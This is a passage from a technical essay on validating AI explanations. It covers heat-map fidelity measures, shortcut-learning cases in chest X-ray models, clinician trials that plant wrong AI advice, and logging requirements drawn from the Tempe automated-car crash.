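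Some models avoid the problem by design. Wienholt and colleagues' MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch independently, and averages the scores to reach its decision. An engineer can find out what a patch contributed by leaving its score out of the average, without altering the image.

### Newer evidence that the measures disagree

Better methods have not settled which measure a manufacturer should use. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, found that insertion, deletion, ROAR and a related measure called ROAD usually rank heat-map methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that Poppi and colleagues built, which can beat the best real methods on existing measures. A supplier who tuned its maps to one score could unintentionally produce something similar.

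*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found a similar split for models that outline objects. The method with the best deletion results did not have the best insertion results. Insertion tended to give higher scores to maps that marked broad areas, so the paper uses it as a supplementary check and doesn't rank methods by it alone.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* combines the two measures by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. A single number is convenient but can hide a disagreement between the measures. In the example with interacting patches, both rankings get exactly 0.20.

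*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of altered images. The network may process those images differently internally from the original. The paper investigates this by optimising maps for the insertion score and then examining the network's hidden computation.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

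If *M* is the region a map marks and *R* is the region a radiologist drew, the intersection over union is

IoU = area(*M* ∩ *R*) / area(*M* ∪ *R*)

IoU is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is the share of X-rays in which the map's highest point lies inside *R*. Saporta and colleagues show an X-ray with an IoU of 0.078 that still counts as a hit, and another with an IoU of 0.682 that counts as a miss.

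Researchers tested seven heat-map methods on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients, covering ten types of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference regions, and three others independently marked the same findings to measure how well radiologists agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its IoU was 26.6% lower than the three radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest.

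Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains some of this. A lesion 70 pixels wide fills about a quarter of one grid cell, so even a map that lit up only the right cell would have an IoU of about 0.24. For small lesions, a Grad-CAM map could not meet a requirement of "IoU of at least 0.5", however faithful it was.

Human agreement also limits how high the threshold can be set. The radiologists' highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart, and Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than they did on two findings. Only 11 X-rays showed a pneumothorax. By the zero-failure rule, even 11 hits out of 11 would only support a claim that the hit rate is at least 76%.

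Arun and colleagues used a simple comparison that other testers should copy. They averaged all the radiologists' outlines in the training and validation data into one fixed map, the same for every patient. They scored maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map marks the diseased pixels and few others. On pneumothorax, the fixed map scored 0.142, and XRAI was the only explanation method that scored significantly better, at 0.224. The U-Net scored 0.404. Most of the explanations were therefore no more plausible than a map that did not depend on the patient's X-ray.

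XRAI was the most plausible method on both datasets but failed the weight test on both. A buyer who chose a method by its overlap with radiologists would have picked one of the methods with the least evidence of fidelity.

More recent plausibility results vary with what testers count as success. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 maps that Grad-CAM produced for a conventional network on three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* uses a much more lenient test, comparing maps with hand-drawn outlines of the whole lungs. A map that covered both lungs would do well without locating any disease.

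### When a map misses the lesion because the model does

A low overlap score can result from a bad model, a bad heat map, or both, and you can't determine which from the score alone. Saporta and colleagues imagine a model that relies on the wrong cue and a faithful map that exposes it. They also imagine a sound model with a bad map, which could lead a hospital to reject software that works.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports a real example of a model relying on the wrong cue. Several published models seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Their developers had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

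DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

Heat maps suggested why. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. These maps would have scored badly against a radiologist's outline, but they were useful because they marked things no radiologist would use.

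The maps only suggested what the model relied on, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this by altering the images. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's letter and fell for the other. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. They also moved the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they appear in many of the positive X-rays, and the predicted odds rose.

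Testing at another hospital would not have found every shortcut. The models could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still do so on the Spanish images. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their experiment supports this for developers who look at many maps and then test a suspected cue by changing it, but less so for a radiologist who sees a single map and has no time for such experiments. Saporta and colleagues consider the methods too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

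MedicalPatchNet shows that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still overlap poorly with the regions radiologists mark. Its maps consist of the patch scores that produce the decision, although the smoother versions average over several shifted copies of the image. The highest point of the map fell within the radiologists' region about half the time, a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a conventional network and 0.814 for radiologists.

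Some of these misses are probably harmless, because a radiologist outlines the whole of an enlarged heart while a model may need only its edge. Others come from shortcuts. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as showing a pneumothorax, the map traced a chest tube.

The design loses little accuracy on average. Across the ten findings with outlines, MedicalPatchNet scored 0.907 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates ill from healthy patients, and the conventional network scored 0.908. MedicalPatchNet did worse on pneumonia, and it can't combine evidence from distant parts of the chest. It also doesn't show what inside a patch produced the score. For pneumothorax, a manufacturer would still have good reason to try such a model before adopting a more elaborate heat map.

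### The requirement, rewritten

The hazard is that the model detects chest tubes instead of air and misses patients whom nobody has treated yet, while a reassuring map over the lung hides the problem. With invented values, the requirement could read:

> When the software reports a pneumothorax, it shall show the radiologist a heat map that marks 10% of the image. In at least 95% of such X-rays, replacing the marked region shall lower the model's score more than replacing any of 19 randomly placed regions of the same shape.

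A map that marked regions at random would succeed on one X-ray in 20. The test should replace the marked region with the same area from an X-ray of a patient without a pneumothorax, and the map should also succeed with a blurred replacement. The specification needs two further checks, because a map can do well on the deletion test for the wrong reasons.

| Check | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
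| The marked region matters to the model | Replace it, and 19 random regions, in X-rays from 59 patients | The marked region has the largest effect in all 59 |
| The map depends on what the model learned | Randomise the weights and compare the maps | The map changes at least as much as between two different patients |
| The map exposes a wrong cue | Train a copy of the model on X-rays with a letter planted in every positive image, and confirm that removing the letter changes the output | The map marks the letter in 59 out of 59 X-rays |

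The planted letter avoids the problem that Saporta and colleagues describe, because the testers know the model relies on the letter. If the map misses it, the error is in the map.

If radiologists also need to know where the air is, that should be a separate requirement. Arun and colleagues recommend meeting it with a model trained to locate disease, such as the U-Net, which did this much better than any heat map.

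The evidence gives good reason to reject a map that does no better than random regions or that persists after everything the model learned is removed. It gives little reason to require a fixed deletion score such as 0.30, because the score depends on what replaces the deleted patches, how large the patches are and how confident the model is initially. For the same ranking, a model that starts at 0.60 confidence will usually get a lower score than one that starts at 0.95.

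The 95% figure is a judgement about the hazard. None of these studies measured how many missed diagnoses a given level of fidelity would prevent, and none ran this exact test, so nobody knows whether current methods would pass it. A faithful map could fail if two areas of the X-ray were each enough for the model to report a finding and the map marked only one. A manufacturer that expects such cases could plan to test 93 X-rays and allow one failure.

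## Clinicians given faulty AI advice: testing whether an explanation helps its user

A heat map can show exactly what the model relied on and still not help the radiologist. If it shows that the model diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest tube, the radiologist still has to notice the tube, recognize that it is a bad reason for the diagnosis, and overrule the software. A hospital might therefore require that "the explanation shall help clinicians notice when the model is wrong". Testing this requires giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

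### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who test explanations on people measure one or more of these outcomes:

- Satisfaction: whether users like the explanation, trust it or feel that they understand it.
- Prediction: whether users can say what the model will output, as in a forward simulation.
- Joint accuracy: how often the user's final decision is right after seeing the advice.
- Appropriate reliance: how often users accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, counted separately.

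The hospital's requirement is about whether clinicians reject wrong advice, and measuring the other outcomes is a poor substitute. In an invented example, 40 clinicians get a model's advice without an explanation and another 40 get it with one. Each makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for five patients, and the advice is wrong for one of the five.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
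| Satisfied clinicians | 22 of 40 (55%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Model's next output predicted correctly | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Right advice accepted | 128 of 160 (80%) | 148 of 160 (92.5%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Right final decisions | 152 of 200 (76%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

The clinicians with the explanation are happier, predict the model better and make more right decisions, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy rises because they accept more of the right advice, which is four times as common as wrong advice in this trial. If the advice were wrong half the time, the explanation would lower accuracy from 70% to 66%. It would have no effect on accuracy at an error rate of about 38%, so testers could make it look helpful or harmful by choosing how many errors to include.

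Many studies measure only outcomes that are easier to test, such as users' trust. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for understandability and trust. In *GANterfactual*, people without medical training tried to predict an AI's output for chest X-rays and reported how much they trusted it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did measure diagnoses, but its participants received only correct advice, so it can't show whether an explanation helps anyone reject a mistake.

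### Heat maps over a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a large trial in *JAMA* in which some of the AI advice was wrong. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

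According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine vignettes came without AI to establish a baseline, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

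The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The researchers expected clinicians to see that something was wrong.

| | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Accuracy |
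|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians performing worse than with no AI.

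Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. Jabbour explains the failure by saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted collarbone means that the model used that region, but a clinician may read it as an inaccurate attempt to show where the disease is. Each participant also saw only three biased predictions, mixed in with sound ones, and, unlike DeGrave and colleagues, could not alter the image to test a suspicion.

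These reasons are plausible, but the trial didn't test them. It was also a web survey of participants who were younger than average, and clinicians who knew more about AI explanations might have done better.

A smaller experiment in the imaging review supports the same conclusion. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. It could also have come from practice or another look at the scan, because the neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

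### Transparent models and unusual cases

Heat maps are post-hoc explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a transparent model does better, in four online experiments with 3,800 people. Laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so that only the presentation differed.

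People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. Following the model's advice on ordinary apartments would have made them more accurate, but they did not follow it significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the odd layout, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

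Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual layout. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the layout essentially eliminated the difference between the groups. In another, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

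Nobody knows how large these effects would be among nurses or doctors. But the experiments suggest that a nurse who can predict what the ward alarm will do (forward simulation) may still miss its mistakes, so a requirement needs to test both abilities. They also suggest remedies that take less work than improving the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help users understand the system and those that make users consider the evidence for themselves. The note about the layout and the early price estimate are both closer to the second kind.

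### Written reasons and citations

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to check than a coloured overlay. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All four groups diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and each of the others received advice from GPT-4 in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

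Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice give this conclusion little support. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. Without that reasoning, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text around the diagnosis was correct. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists shown its reasoning had better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this, but the advantage was not significant in the cases where all three forms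 of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues fairly object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice mattered most. However, the step-by-step advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, too few to show much about whether it helps radiologists catch errors.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses. When its top entry was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

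*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of citations in which 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. Before giving their final answer, the physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

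Chanda and colleagues measured reliance only where it could change the result. When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of decisions. They kept their own answer in 64.6% of decisions where they were right at first and the model was wrong. These rates change when the decisions are split by whether the physician thought a citation supported the model.

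| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw passages that appeared to support the AI's advice accepted more of it, both correct and faulty. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues think such passages may be more dangerous than no citation at all.

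The trial can't prove that, because nobody assigned good and bad citations at random. A physician who is already half convinced by an answer may read the passage beneath it more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from 48 decisions, and no group saw the answers without citations.

The two trials' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, model advice raised average accuracy, and neither shows that an explanation made wrong advice easier to reject. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly summarizes the wider research as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians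 were more resilient. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more often, despite containing a fair number of errors.

### Should validation replace explanations?

Two years before the Jabbour trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce justified trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation on data from the developers' own setting (internal validation) and from elsewhere (external validation), and cautioned against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

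*To explain or not to explain?* collects further arguments for their position. Clinicians may care more about whether a source is reliable than how it reached its answer, as with other sources they trust. They may also mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

One reply is that explanations can expose faults that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of items in patients' records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Such a model could pass validation at any hospital where priests visit the dying, then fail when visiting habits change. This is a good argument for giving explanations to developers and to the clinicians who evaluate a model, but it doesn't address Ghassemi and colleagues' main claim, which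 concerns a doctor looking at one patient.

Validation measures how often a model is wrong, but it does not identify which patients the errors will affect. A model that is right for 95% of patients is wrong for one in 20, and someone has to catch those errors. Explanations have not been shown to help doctors do so. As in aviation, a warning that the patient is unlike the training data might work better than either validation or explanations.

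Explanations are also useful for reasons other than detecting errors. A doctor who is responsible for a decision may need reasons to depart from the model's advice, and American law grants some software an exemption only if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. A validation report alone would not show them that basis.

On the present evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a safety case should not count an explanation as a safeguard by default. But validation has to include the clinicians who use the model. Jabbour's biased model would have done harm in a hospital that relied on clinicians to correct it, and testing the model alone would not have measured how much. A trial with clinicians can measure that harm and also establish whether an explanation helps.

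### A trial with planted errors

For the respiratory software, the requirement could read as follows, with invented values:

> When the software suggests a cause of respiratory failure, it shall show the clinician the reasons on the same screen. In normal working time, clinicians who see the reasons shall reject a larger share of wrong suggestions than clinicians who see only the suggestions, and shall reject no more than 10% of correct suggestions.

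The planted errors should be real mistakes made by the model where possible. Some will come with an explanation that looks wrong, such as a heat map over the collarbones. In others, the heat map will highlight the right part of the lung but the model's finding will be wrong, so the explanation will look sensible. A trial that includes only the first kind will make the explanation seem more helpful than it is, because the second kind is where it might make clinicians' decisions worse.

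Errors also have to be rare enough that clinicians don't start looking for them. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list omitted the right diagnosis in eight of 16 vignettes. This design is efficient, but few doctors would keep trusting a product that failed half the time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues used a more realistic design. They first showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, and then made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

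The study should randomly assign clinicians to see the same suggestions with or without explanations. A third group could see sham explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test on ten cases, in which physicians were not told that the factors in an explanation and their contributions had been shuffled. If sham explanations persuade clinicians as well as real ones do, the clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

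Participants have to resemble the people who will use the software. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions cut the share of correctly rated mammograms from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A manufacturer who recruited only senior radiologists would therefore underestimate how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy among less experienced users.

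Working conditions matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases. It instead tested an assistant that made suggestions while doctors talked to a simulated patient. For the respiratory software, the testers could time clinicians on a ward, then allow the same time per patient in the trial and include the usual interruptions.

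Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's advice, so they could see who changed their answer. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that committing to an answer first may itself help people catch mistakes. The main trial should therefore ask for a first diagnosis only if the finished product will.

### How many clinicians the trial needs

The zero-failure rule used for other requirements can show that clinicians catch a certain share of errors. Showing that an explanation raises that share takes a comparison between two groups, which needs more decisions. Let *p*₁ be the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians reject without reasons, *p*₂ the share with them, and *p̄* the average of the two. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

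*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂.

For a rise from 60% to 75%, *p̄* is 0.675. The two terms in the square bracket are 1.298 and 0.549. Squaring their sum gives 3.41, and dividing that by 0.15² gives about 152 decisions per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to only 65% would require nearly 1,500 decisions per group.

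With 152 decisions in each group, an observed rise of about 11 percentage points would be statistically significant. That would be evidence of some benefit, but not of a 15-point benefit. A buyer who wants proof of at least 15 points has to require that the whole confidence interval lie above 15, and pay for a larger trial.

Only decisions about wrong suggestions count towards the 152. A clinician who reviews 20 patients, four of them with planted errors, contributes four decisions. Like one driver's repeated responses to the turning assistant, these can't be treated as independent, so the 152 must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation between one clinician's decisions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

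| Planted errors per clinician | Clinicians per group if *ρ* = 0.2 | Clinicians per group if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 4 | 61 | 95 |
| 10 | 43 | 84 |
| 20 | 37 | 80 |

Showing each clinician four errors instead of one greatly reduces the number of clinicians needed, but showing more than ten reduces it little further. With *ρ* at 0.2, the trial needs at least 31 clinicians per group however many patients each one reviews. The team won't know *ρ* in advance and should estimate it from a pilot study.

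The analysis has to allow for the same dependence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for each participant's tendency to estimate high or low. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, grouped its data by the 20 residents who took part and still warned that its sample was small.

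If every clinician sees the same four planted errors, the trial may show that the explanation helps with those four but provide little evidence about whether it helps with others, so the errors should come from a larger pool.

### Fitting the trial into usability testing

Medical device makers already test their products on users. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, requires manufacturers to describe the users and conditions of use, and to identify scenarios in which a mistake in using the device could hurt someone. They then try out designs during development (formative evaluation) and test the finished interface (summative evaluation). If the hazardous scenarios include a clinician accepting a wrong suggestion, planted errors belong in both evaluations.

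The formative rounds are the time to find out why clinicians miss errors. An observer can watch six or eight clinicians work through cases, then ask about each wrong suggestion they accepted. In the Jabbour trial, such interviews might have shown whether clinicians ignored the heat maps, misread them, or saw the problem but trusted the model anyway, each of which needs a different fix.

Summative tests are often small and usually have no comparison group. If 15 clinicians each get one planted error and all of them reject it, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that at least about 82% of similar clinicians would reject such an error when using the finished display. That may be enough to accept the device, but the manufacturer still needs a comparison group to claim in the safety case that the explanation helped.

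## Automated driving: explanations for drivers, developers and crash investigators

A clinician often has minutes to weigh up a recommendation, but a driver may have only a second or two, because a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's practical guidance for the automotive industry, identifies different stakeholders and different types of explanation for them. Drivers, developers and investigators each need a separate set of requirements, as with the turning assistant.

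### What to tell drivers, and when

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) tested short spoken messages on 64 people driving a simulator that sometimes braked by itself. Before it braked, some drivers heard a "how" message ("The car is braking"), some a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), and others both or neither. Drivers preferred the "why" message and drove better with it, while the "how" message alone led to poor driving. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. A manufacturer that chose the message by satisfaction ratings could therefore reject the safest option.

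The timing of explanations also matters. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated automated car that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all. In a fourth condition, the driver could approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload.

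*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman et al., 2025) tested the effect of wrong explanations in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. The errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving, even though the driving was identical. This response is reasonable if wrong explanations are a sign of a faulty model. But it also means that a car with polished explanations could gain more trust than its driving justifies.

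None of these results shows that an explanation helps a driver take over from a car that has been driving itself. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) provides a useful way to measure takeover performance, although it studied drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity, not explanations. Drivers took over in nine simulator scenarios, which combined three traffic densities with three distracting tasks. The researchers measured reaction time, the drivers' own ratings of the takeover, and its objective quality. An explanation might make drivers react sooner but steer worse, so a requirement should cover at least reaction time and objective quality.

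The length of a message also limits when it can help. Suppose a voice speaks 2.5 words a second, the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond after the message ends, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s². The car needs about 29 metres to stop from 20 m/s once braking begins.

| Message | Speaking time | Distance covered before braking | Latest start before reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 0.8 seconds | 46 metres | 3.7 seconds |
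| "The car is braking because a cyclist is crossing from the left" | 4.8 seconds | 126 metres | 7.7 seconds |

Some drivers will act before the voice finishes, but a safety requirement shouldn't depend on that. With invented values, it could read:

> When the car asks the driver to take over because of an obstacle, it shall state the obstacle's position in no more than three words, starting at least four seconds before the car would reach it. At least 95% of drivers shall then avoid the obstacle.

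If all 59 drivers in a simulator test avoid the obstacle, the result can support this claim under the zero-failure rule. To show that the words helped, the testers also need a comparison group that hears only a tone.

Passengers in a driverless car can't take over, so most explanations for them serve comfort rather than safety. An exception is a message such as "Waiting for traffic, please stay seated," which is meant to keep passengers from opening the door into traffic when the car stops unexpectedly. Testers can count how many passengers reach for the door with and without the message.

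### How investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the software's log to work out what had happened. Lidar, which appears throughout the log, measures distance with laser light.

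| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, by lidar | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and the left lane | None |
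| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

In 2018, an automated Uber test car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her in plenty of time, so investigators could rule out a detection failure. The fault was in how the software used the detections.

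The software used an object's class and previous positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the previous positions. It couldn't detect sideways movement from a single position, so it relied on assumptions about the new class. It treated an unknown object as stationary and could assume that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept changing the pedestrian's class and discarding the positions that showed this movement.

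When the software finally recognised an emergency, another design rule made it withhold braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The rule was meant to prevent needless braking after false alarms, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

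The log can be used to calculate the latest point at which a correct prediction would have let the car stop in time. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Stopping from about 44 mph within those limits takes roughly 41 metres. The car was that far from the point of impact a little over two seconds before it hit her. According to the log, the software still classified her at that moment as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

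The log records the first detection of the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the pedestrian becomes visible in the forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night also found considerably better visibility than the dash-camera video shows. The video alone would therefore have been misleading, since it might suggest that nobody could have reacted much earlier.

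The investigators also needed evidence from outside the software's log. A camera inside the car showed that the operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's movements separately, so the investigators could check that data against the software's log. They also had to know Uber's design rules to understand why a change of class affected the prediction, which a table of classes and paths doesn't show by itself.

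Even so, the table doesn't show why the classification switched each time between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. A developer would have to replay the sensor data through the same version of the software to find out what triggered each switch.

Because the classes kept changing, a voice message that named the object to the driver could have said "vehicle", "unknown object" or "bicycle", none of which was right. "Obstacle left" would have been correct for most of the approach.

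### What the record has to contain

The reconstruction suggests a requirement for the log, again with invented values:

> After a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, the car shall keep a record of the 30 seconds before the event and the five seconds after it. The record shall show, at least ten times a second, every detected object's position, speed, class and predicted path, the car's planned path, and any action the software withheld, with the rule it applied. The car shall also keep the raw sensor data, all alerts, the operator's actions and the software version.

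It is easy to forget to log the actions the system withheld. Without them, an investigator would see that the car recognised an emergency and did nothing for a second, and might suspect a broken brake. The logging rate matters because several changes at Tempe happened a tenth of a second apart, so a log with one entry a second would have missed most of them.

The turning assistant's fault-injection test would suit this requirement, but some of the planted faults should be bad design rules instead of broken parts. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A test in which investigators only have to find a dead camera would not show whether they could find a rule that discards useful data.

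Raw sensor data also let a company check a software fix. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. An investigator with the recorded sensor data and the new software could test this claim by replaying the data through the software. The replay is reliable only until the new software brakes, because after that the car's sensors would have recorded a different scene.

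Current UN rules require much less. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a car to store time-stamped records of events, including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. UN Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, which save measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. These records help to establish whether the driver or the system was driving and how the car moved.

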